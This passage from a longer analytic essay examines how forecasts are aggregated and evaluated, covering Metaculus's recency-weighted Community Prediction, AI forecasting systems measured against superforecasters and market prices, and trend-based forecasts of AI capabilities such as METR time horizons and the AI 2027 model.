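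The elite crowd that performed so well in Atanasov and colleagues' study came from a large pool, while the Metaculus employee could choose only among the people who had answered each question. On a question with 50 forecasters, the "best" 30 were most of the crowd. The two results are compatible, and a buyer who can recruit from thousands has more to gain from selection than one limited to the people who happen to answer.

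### What recency weighting adds

Much of the Community Prediction's accuracy comes from giving more weight to recent forecasts. The table compares several methods on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, using the last forecasts before each question ended. The algorithm's score covers only 774 of those questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.138 |
| Plain median | 0.134 |
| Recency-weighted average | 0.122 |
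| Recency-weighted median (Community Prediction) | 0.121 |
| Recency-weighted average of log-odds | 0.116 |
| The same, extremised by a factor of about √3 | 0.111 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.111 |

Recency weighting improved the median's score by 0.013. In the commenter's figures, the algorithm beat the Community Prediction at resolution by less than half as much, 0.005. Averaging log-odds instead of taking the median improved the score by another 0.005, and extremising with Neyman and Roughgarden's factor then brought it level with the algorithm's. That factor came from theory and was not tuned to these questions. The amount of extremising mattered, because on a slightly smaller set of questions a factor of 2.5 improved the Brier score by only 0.001 and worsened the log score.

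The last comparison is approximate because the sets of questions differed. Even so, a user could apparently have matched the secret algorithm with a public formula that needs only the dated forecasts, not the forecasters' track records. The case for keeping the algorithm secret was therefore weak on yes-or-no questions, even where it beat the median.

Recency weighting helps much less earlier in a question's life. In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024) scored several methods on 650 Metaculus questions at an early, a middle and a late date. The plain median had an average score of 0.143, where lower is better. Using only the latest 20% of forecasts gave the same score, and exponentially decaying weights did worse, at 0.151. Early on, few forecasts are out of date, so discarding the older ones mostly makes the crowd smaller.

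Hassoun and colleagues used an exponential weighting that discounted older forecasts much more steeply than the Community Prediction's formula does. It put about half the weight on the newest seven forecasts regardless of how many a question had, and their questions had 893 on average. The gain of 0.013 and the lack of any gain here therefore come from different formulas as well as different scoring times.

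Hassoun and colleagues' own method is designed to detect when the crowd has learned something new. For each moment in a question's history, it estimates the probability that the forecasts before and after come from different distributions. It then weights each forecast by the estimated probability that it came after the latest change. On a 2017 question about whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019, the crowd's forecasts shifted during a burst of activity in early August. By October, forecasts made after the shift had weights between 0.8 and 1, and earlier ones had less than 0.25. Across the 650 questions, the weighted median had an average score of 0.137, modestly better than the plain median's 0.143. The method is more complicated than the Community Prediction, but the researchers published both the method and their code.

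Metaculus now also limits stale forecasts by removing them from the aggregate. By default, a forecast expires after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user updates or reaffirms it, so there is less need to correct for stale forecasts through weighting.

### The end of the Metaculus Prediction

Metaculus rewrote its whole site in 2024 and made the code open source. It later reported that a third of its code contributors came from outside the company and that a dozen organisations had made their own copies.

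Metaculus retired the algorithm in November 2024, soon after the rewrite. In *Updates to Metaculus API*, christian had told programmers that both aggregates would remain available through the new data interface, with the Community Prediction renamed "recency_weighted". Users can now view the algorithm's forecasts only in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer. The company doesn't give a reason for the retirement in its FAQ, so the retirement is not evidence that it had found the algorithm inaccurate.

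Metaculus now presents the Community Prediction as its proven aggregate in *Less Noise, More Truth*. It reports that the Community Prediction reached the 99.5th percentile in the 2023 ACX tournament, a public forecasting contest with thousands of participants, and the 97.7th percentile in 2024. These percentiles compare a crowd with individual forecasters, whom crowds usually beat, so they do not show how much accuracy, if any, Metaculus gave up when it retired the algorithm.

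## AI forecasting systems against averages and market prices

The secret Metaculus algorithm only combined forecasts that people had already made. AI forecasting systems also make the forecasts themselves, so an outsider has more to check: the language model, the articles it used and the formula that turned its answers into one probability. In 2026 a few of these systems roughly matched the best human forecasters on public tests, but most systems on the main benchmark still do worse than a market price that anyone can look up.

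### How the systems work

A language model's training data end at a fixed date, so most systems begin by searching for more recent news. In simpler designs, the model writes a few queries at the start and uses only those results. In "agentic" designs, it uses the first results to choose further searches. In both, the model then reasons about the evidence and gives a probability.

The same model can give different answers to the same question, because its output is partly random and its searches may find different articles. Developers therefore run it several times, or use several models, and combine the results. Many then adjust the combined probability to correct systematic errors, such as probabilities that are too close to 50%.

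In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system of this kind that they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research each question separately. A supervisor agent reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them, for example by checking a base rate. It then proposes a new forecast and rates its own confidence. If that confidence is high, the system adopts the new forecast. Otherwise it keeps the simple average of the ten agents' forecasts. Finally, it extremises the result by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor of √3, a step that Alur and colleagues call Platt scaling.

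They publish the design and the correction but not the names of their two search providers, and one of their news sources is an in-house collection. Cassi AI and Torchcast disclose less. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for and filters news, and collects forecasts from several models. Another language model then reads their reasoning and gives the final answer. Torchcast describes its system only as a proprietary arrangement of several agents that uses both its own and commercial models. The developer of nostreambot, a successful tournament bot, has published its code, but the bot relies on commercial language models whose parameters are secret, so outsiders still cannot inspect the whole system.

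### What each part of the AIA Forecaster added

Alur and colleagues tested their system by adding or removing one part at a time, a method called ablation. They used 498 questions from the July 2024 round of ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters.

| Method | Brier score | Gain over the simple average |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 | −0.0042 |
| Language model merges the ten forecasts | 0.1168 | −0.0028 |
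| Simple average of ten | 0.1140 | 0 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 | 0.0002 |
| Supervisor agent that also searches | 0.1125 | 0.0015 |
| Simple average, correction fitted on other data | 0.1104 | 0.0036 |
| Simple average, fixed correction of √3 | 0.1076 | 0.0064 |

Averaging ten forecasts improved the score by 0.0042. Averaging reduces only the random part of the error, and ten runs remove nine-tenths of that part, so it must have been about 0.0047 for a single run. This corresponds to a scatter of about seven percentage points around the model's average answer. Even averaging an unlimited number of runs would have lowered the score only to about 0.1135, because all the runs share the model's other errors.

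A language model asked to read the ten forecasts and write a better one achieved only a third of the improvement that averaging did. Alur and colleagues inspected its reasoning and found that it gave outliers too much weight. When asked instead to pick the best of the ten, it did even worse, scoring 0.1191.

The supervisor did better than the average once it could run its own searches, but its gain of 0.0015 could be partly luck. Alur and colleagues report two scores for a single random forecast: 0.1182 in their comparison of averaging methods and 0.1199 in their comparison of supervisors. These estimates of the same quantity differ by 0.0017, which is more than the supervisor's gain.

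The fixed correction improved the average about four times as much as the supervisor did, and it takes one line in a spreadsheet. The complete system, which uses both, also scored 0.1076, so the published scores don't show that the supervisor adds anything once the correction is applied.

Fitting the correction to data did not help much. When Alur and colleagues fitted it on the same benchmark, leaving out one question at a time, the score was 0.1071, barely better than with the fixed factor. When they fitted it on a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, and only a little over half of the gain remained. As with weights, a fixed number was safer than one estimated from somewhat different data.

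Search mattered more than any of these steps. Without it, the system scored 0.1230, 0.0090 worse than the average with the best search. Switching from the weaker search provider to the stronger one improved the score by about 0.004, and letting the model choose its follow-up queries improved it by about 0.003. Search made a much larger difference on 64 prediction-market questions that were still open when the system made its forecasts in August 2025. The system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is worse than answering 50% every time. An outsider can easily repeat the averaging and the correction, but not the search, because the provider's name is secret.

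On the ForecastBench questions, the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110. The AI system's uncorrected average did slightly worse and its corrected average slightly better. Alur and colleagues report that their system still led when they extremised the superforecasters' median by its best-performing factor, 1.72, but they describe the system and the superforecasters as statistically indistinguishable. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research published in May 2026, describes the report as the most careful of its kind but not as proof of parity, because the questions had already resolved and later news could have leaked into the system's searches.

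The system did less well against prices from heavily traded prediction markets. On 322 questions, each with forecasts for five dates, it scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A mixture of the two did slightly better than the price alone. On the 64 open questions, the system did better than the price, scoring 0.100 against 0.111, but Alur and colleagues say the sample is too small to establish a difference.

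### Combining different language models

Ten runs of one model share most of their errors, so adding a different model should help more than adding an eleventh run. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic asked which five forecasts to combine if a budget allows only five per question. They chose from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model that Mantic had trained on forecasting questions. The best combination had two forecasts from Mantic's model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Grok was the third most accurate model by itself, but removing it would have reduced the combination's accuracy most because its forecasts were least like the others'.

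The effect was small. The best team without Grok scored 1.7 points less on a scale where answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, so it typically gave the actual outcome about 1.2% less probability. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best of 101 possible teams on the same 113 questions they used to score it, so some of its lead is probably luck. Every team was a plain average of its five forecasts, so the result is about which models to include, not how to weight them. Besides using different models, giving them different evidence may help. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, agents are less prone to herding when each receives its own share of the evidence.

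Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested whether weights learned from past outcomes could beat the average. Fifteen language models without search gave probabilities for questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Douven used 160 older questions to fit a logistic regression, which gives each model a weight, and a small neural network, then tested both on 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended.

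| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Answering 50% every time | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Simple average | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The learned methods beat the average by a wide margin, but only the logistic regression beat answering 50% to every question, and not by much. It beat the average on just 46 of the 94 questions, so its lead over the average came from large wins on a minority of questions.

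Douven thinks the learned methods work by exploiting differences between the models' errors. As evidence, he cites a simple formula that scored 0.243, which subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and applies the logistic function to the difference. But this formula cannot give a forecast below 27% or above 73%. Much of its success may therefore come from avoiding extreme forecasts, and an average pulled towards 50% would have been a harder baseline to beat than the plain average. The AIA Forecaster's forecasts had to be pushed away from 50% instead, because its models had access to news and their forecasts were not extreme enough. A fixed factor such as √3 is therefore not safe for every set of models.

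Leakage had also distorted how well the models appeared to perform. The average of five small models scored 36% worse than the average of ten commercial ones on Douven's original 208 questions, but only 9% worse on the 94 clean questions.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used much more data in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They took forecasts by 70 language models from ForecastBench and formed 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. They tested whether combining two weaker models could match the strongest one in their group. A simple average of the two forecasts matched or beat the strongest model for 6% of the 1,121 pairs, while learned weights did so for 28%. Learned weights matched or beat both members of the pair 96% of the time, compared with 66% for the average.

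Learning the weights probably worked here because, by the earlier break-even calculation, estimating only two weights from at least 500 outcomes should add less than half a percent to the expected error. An economist making quarterly forecasts would need more than a century to collect that many outcomes, while a language model can answer hundreds of questions in a day. However, developers replace their models every few months, and weights learned for an old model may not suit its successor.

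The comparison probably makes the learned weights look better than they are. Peng and colleagues split the questions into training and test sets at random, not by date. Some were parts of the same compound question, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or only in the first, so one part could be in the training set and another in the test set. The weights also didn't have to add up to 1. With two weights of 0.4, the combined forecast is 80% of the average, which would correct a general lean towards "yes" like the one Spiro found. Peng and colleagues checked this and concluded that recalibrating individual models does not generally explain the gains.

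Even with learned weights, 72% of the pairs did worse than the strongest model, so a buyer who can afford that model would usually do better using it. Adding more weak models barely helped. At least one combination matched the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with either four or five.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the questions on the benchmark, which the institute runs, come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Cassi AI's system ranked first, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also at parity. Cassi's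 system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events.

A test of the hypothesis that Cassi was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The difference between them was therefore not statistically significant, but this does not establish that they are equally accurate. The institute acknowledged this and wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Parity came slightly earlier than November 2026, the date extrapolated from the institute's 2025 figures.

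Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline dates from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. The AI systems have since answered newer questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty, and it admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but its objection is sound. Superforecasters can now use AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from an older language model improved accuracy by 24% to 28%.

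The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline. Good Judgment doubted this would help if the superforecasters again worked alone and without updating their forecasts.

Good Judgment's other objection was that AI models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for each market question, and the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also described a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions but did not beat it. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. By Good Judgment's account, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, but the US central bank schedules only eight a year, so the record is short.

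### The copier line

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous author Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the market price as their forecast. The analysis covered 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench market questions that had resolved by August 2026.

The benchmark allows for difficulty by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions that had resolved from the 2024 round, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. ForecastBench then adds back the market's average error across all questions, 0.0769, which gives 0.0596, and converts the result to an index where higher is better:

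index = 100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6

For this adjustment, ForecastBench uses the market price on the day forecasts are due. The price in the prompt is ten days older and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score about 0.0076 higher. A system that copied the prompt price would therefore score 0.0845, or an index of 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
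|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The baseline models improved greatly when they were given the market price, but they would have done better still by repeating it. Alur and colleagues found the same on 76 market questions, where a language model with the price but no search scored 0.103, worse than the price alone at 0.096. Their system scored 0.075 with both search and the price, so a good system can add information to a market price.

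Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries on ForecastBench were significantly less accurate than the market. The post says these forecasters lost to "the price they were handed", but the test used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer. Even a forecaster that exactly copied the price in its prompt would tend to lose this comparison. That forecaster's score is a fairer standard, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored at or below it.

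None of the 527 entries beat the market significantly after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks it is fair to test these two separately because other people had already singled them out. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference point since 2024, but less so for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its high score on some of the same questions.

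A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. In one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. But half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where a careful independent forecaster would often end up close to the price too. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

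Dominus also found that index scores from different months are not comparable. The superforecasters' forecasts did not change between April and August, but their index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the pool of questions had become harder. Anyone who compared an AI system's August score with the superforecasters' April score would have underrated the system.

Where a well-traded market exists, its price is a natural baseline for a secret system, because it is public, is free to look up and comes with a date. It is also harder to beat than an average of a few language models. However, a market price is not a transparent model in the sense used here, since nobody can see why each trader bought or sold.

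### Metaculus's bot tournaments

Metaculus tests bots on questions that are still open and has professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. This largely avoids both leakage and an outdated human baseline. It combines each side's forecasts into a median. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* gives the score for an event that happens as

100 × ln(bots' median / professionals' median)

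A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead in every season as evidence against parity. The 2026 results, which came out later, overturn that argument. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the gap between professionals and AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the gap, which implies a standard error of about three points. The summer data are therefore compatible with a lead of about six points for either side.

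A simple median of ten opaque systems produced this near-tie. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Including more bots made the median much worse. The team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so it typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did. In Metaculus's earlier test with humans, small groups of the best forecasters did not clearly beat the whole crowd. Bots may be different because their errors are more alike. If those errors are as closely correlated as the ones Spiro measured, going from ten bots to 274 reduces the error variance by only about 3%, which does little to offset the extra bots' lower accuracy.

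According to Metaculus, 173 bots competed on 297 questions in the spring, and the team compared with the professionals was made up of the ten bots that finished highest. A user could not have known in advance exactly which ten those would be. Choosing ten bots by the previous season's results would be a more realistic test, and would probably give a somewhat worse score.

The tournaments also give some idea of how much a developer's secret engineering improves forecasts. In autumn 2025, the five best bots beat a simple Metaculus bot by 5 to 11 points per question, which *AI forecasting in 2026* equates with about nine months of progress in the underlying language models. The advantage is real but probably overestimated, since Metaculus picked the five after the results were in. The time developers reported spending on their bots had almost no correlation with the bots' scores, and some of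 the ten best had taken less than 40 hours to build. Of the developers who won prizes, 86% combined several forecasts per question.

### Cup places and trading profits

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. A simple Metaculus bot came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. But it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so it may have beaten many of the less active entrants simply by answering more questions.

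More elaborate systems finished higher. The forecasting company Preseen took third place in the same contest. By 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading the summer contest with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, while Cassi was fourth and Mantic fifth. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports these figures in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he now thinks they are close. The August standings were provisional, and with so many bots, one could lead partly by luck. It is harder to explain by luck three commercial systems placing near the top in two successive contests.

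In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder said his company was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believed them both.

If the first story is accurate, luck is an unlikely explanation. At fair prices, the chance of turning $35 into $2 million is at most 35 in 2 million, or about 1 in 57,000. But many people trade on these markets, and the few who make a fortune are the most likely to talk about it. The profits could also come from reacting to news faster than other traders, which takes speed more than forecasting skill.

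Such profits would be consistent with the ForecastBench results, because ForecastBench scores a system on all the questions, while a trader can bet only where her system strongly disagrees with the market. She could make money with a system that is less accurate than the market overall if she could tell which of those disagreements to trust.

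## Forecasts of AI capabilities

People forecast AI progress mainly by taking the median of many people's estimates, extending a trend line, or building a model with many interacting parts. All of these can be public, so secrecy is less of a problem here than with COMPAS or the old Metaculus algorithm. The bigger problem is their short track record. Only a few years of forecasts have resolved, and the milestones people care about most, such as the automation of AI research, will each happen at most once.

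### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first forecast alone. They then exchanged arguments within their own group and later in mixed teams, and could revise their numbers at each stage. The institute rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments, and summarised each group's forecasts by their median.

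The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. The domain experts gave an 8.6% chance. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that level in 2025, scoring 35 of 42 points, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

On this question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Averaging the two groups' forecasts gives 5.5%, which scores 0.89. Extremising would have made both groups' forecasts worse. Multiplying the log-odds by √3, the factor that worked well on Metaculus questions and in the AIA Forecaster, lowers 2.3% to 0.15% and 8.6% to 1.6%.

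If the experts' 8.6% was right, such an event would still happen about one time in twelve, so one bad miss is weak evidence against them. But the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's 38 near-term questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

### Todd's review

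More forecasts have resolved since then. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

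| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
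| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

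Several of the misses in the table may reflect a single mistake about the pace of progress, because a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming too, and its developer earns more. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Other forecasts have overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger tracks 11 prominent public predictions, of which five have been settled, and only the one about the Olympiad came true. The other four overestimated AI, including predictions that it would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately picks the most prominent claims, so it is a poor guide to what most forecasters thought, but it does show that the errors have not all been in the same direction.

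### Why averaging did not help

As the earlier formula shows, averaging does not reduce a bias that forecasters share. Suppose a group's guesses for the FrontierMath score were centred on 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. For an outcome of 94%, one forecaster's expected squared error is 64² + 15² = 4,321. Averaging any number of these guesses can remove at most the 225 due to scatter, or about 5% of the total. The survey of researchers had over 1,000 respondents, and adding another 1,000 like them would hardly have changed its median.

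Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and other forecasters may well have made the same ones. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between it and the older, slower one. This is a kind of averaging, and it did badly for the reason Qian and colleagues gave in their case of one correct model and one poor one. Second, he had misread how benchmark scores rise. If a score has just gone from 2% to 4%, a similar advance later on takes it from 10% to 20%, but he had expected closer to 12%.

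Weighting people by their past accuracy would not have solved the problem either, because a track record is evidence only about similar questions. Superforecasters had the best records on geopolitical questions, where forecasts of little change are often right. Those records would have given them the most weight on AI questions, where they were among the least accurate.

An aggregator could try to correct the bias by moving every forecast towards faster progress. This would have helped in 2025, but it depends on the bias staying the same. By the end of that year, Todd had changed his methods and his forecasts had become more accurate, so the correction might have overshot. The same correction would not work on other technologies. In the 2022 tournament, both groups overestimated improvements in climate technology.

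### Metaculus on AI questions

In 2023 Metaculus published a review of its own record on AI, covering 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and 88 on numbers or dates. It scored the number and date questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which treats every possible threshold in a forecaster's distribution as a yes-or-no question ("will the value be below this?") and averages the Brier scores. Lower is better for both measures.

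| Method | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The baseline forecast is 50% for every yes-or-no question and a flat distribution for every numerical one. Both aggregates beat it, but the median did so only by a small margin on yes-or-no questions. Across all topics, the same median scored 0.127.

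The secret algorithm beat the median by 0.025 on yes-or-no questions and did slightly worse on numerical ones. That lead is five times as large as its lead across all topics, but it comes from only 64 questions. If the two forecasts typically differed by 10 to 15 percentage points, the standard error of the lead would be about 0.012 to 0.019, so luck could explain much of it. When Metaculus simulated outcomes on the assumption that the median was perfectly calibrated, the median still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

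Someone who wanted one method for all AI questions would therefore have had no clear reason to choose the algorithm. The questions covered company funding, laws and hardware as well as what AI could do. Metaculus warned that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any specific question, such as when AI will match human abilities in general.

### METR's trend line

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task an AI can complete. It begins with a set of mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people take over each one. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success at each length. In a simplified form the curve is

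chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, and METR calls h the model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon thus succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. The threshold of 50% is a choice. With β = 1, the same model would have a horizon of only 15 minutes if METR required an 80% success rate.

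METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where equal steps are equal multiples, and draws a straight line through the points. The slope of the line gives a doubling time. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months, then after m months it will be

H = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

METR's first estimate, published in March 2025, was that AI time horizons double every seven months. Anyone with a list of horizons and dates can repeat the calculation, which makes it about as transparent as a forecast can be. But the result depends heavily on which models the forecaster includes.

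ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* reports about 3.5 months on more recent models. Starting from one hour, these rates give very different results two years later:

| Doubling time | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 hours |
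| 185 days | 15 hours |
| 135 days | 42 hours |
| 4 months | 64 hours |
| 3.5 months | 116 hours |

Eleven hours is a long day's work, and 116 hours is nearly three working weeks. METR noted in its original report that the doubling time since 2024 might be only three to five months, but based that estimate on just six data points. A careful forecaster could have defended either trend line. Using all the data reduces noise but includes years that may no longer be relevant, while using only recent models leaves out those years but increases noise. Economists face the same choice when they decide how much of a forecaster's record to use in setting weights.

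The line also need not be straight. To examine whether AI capabilities had accelerated, the research group Epoch AI considered a single straight line, a line with a break in it, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several curves that steepen continuously. Curves like these can fit past data about equally well but produce very different forecasts.

### The AI Futures Project's model

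The best-known model with many parts comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later.

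The scenario's timelines model predicted when an AI would outperform the best human programmers. One of its two methods started from METR's estimate of AI's current time horizon and a guess at the horizon such an AI would need. Each run used a doubling time drawn at random from a plausible range, and chance also determined whether later doublings would take the same time or less. The model then sped up progress as AI began to help with research. Thousands of runs produced a distribution of dates.

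In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, based on the group's report and code. The main target was the "superexponential" option, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones together take only 9T more:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, wherever it starts. If the first doubling takes four months, that happens after 40 months, whether today's AI can do one-hour tasks or one-second tasks. The assumed shape of the curve then affects the result much more than METR's measurements of current AI systems, which look like the model's main evidence.

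The next table starts from one hour and uses 2,000 hours, about a working year, as an illustrative target:

| First doubling | Later doublings | Horizon after 24 months | Months to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months each | 11 hours | 77 |
| 7 months | Each 10% shorter | 16 hours | 48 |
| 4 months | 4 months each | 64 hours | 44 |
| 4 months | Each 10% shorter | 415 hours | 27 |

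titotal thought the group had given too little reason for preferring this curve, and showed that several quite different stories fitted METR's data about equally well. The critique also identified places where the written description of the model didn't match its code.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, replied that month. He accepted several corrections and revised the model and its documentation, but defended the accelerating curve. An AI that can do any task a person can do, however long, has an infinite horizon by METR's definition. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must reach infinity in a finite time, which steady doubling can't do. This is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually. But it doesn't show when the steepening starts or whether 10% is the right amount, and those assumptions determine the date.

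The doubling time has shortened since then, as the accelerating curve implied. But the data would look much the same if the trend had changed once, in 2024, from one straight line to a steeper one, so it is still unclear which description is right.

The exchange was possible because the group had published its model, so titotal, unlike COMPAS's critics, could read the code. Few readers have the skill or patience to do that, so for most people the model was as hard to follow as a secret one. They had to depend on a critic willing to do the work unpaid.

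### Revisions since the critique

The group replaced the model around the end of 2025. The new one is built on "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the programming in AI research and gets better at choosing experiments. This speeds up research, which increases effective compute further. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

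The forecast still used METR's time horizon to set how much effective compute the milestone requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that this method had "huge weaknesses". One is that it's unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Another is that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should steepen, which greatly affects the forecast. This second weakness is close to titotal's main objection.

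They now prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles and extend that trend. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, uplift minus 1 is 0.5. If that doubles every six months, it will be 2 after a year, and engineers will work three times as fast. Uplift is easier to connect to the milestone than a time horizon is, but the figures come largely from engineers' own reports.

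The forecasts have moved in both directions:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, medians somewhat later |
| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
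| November 2026 | All the authors: Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 |

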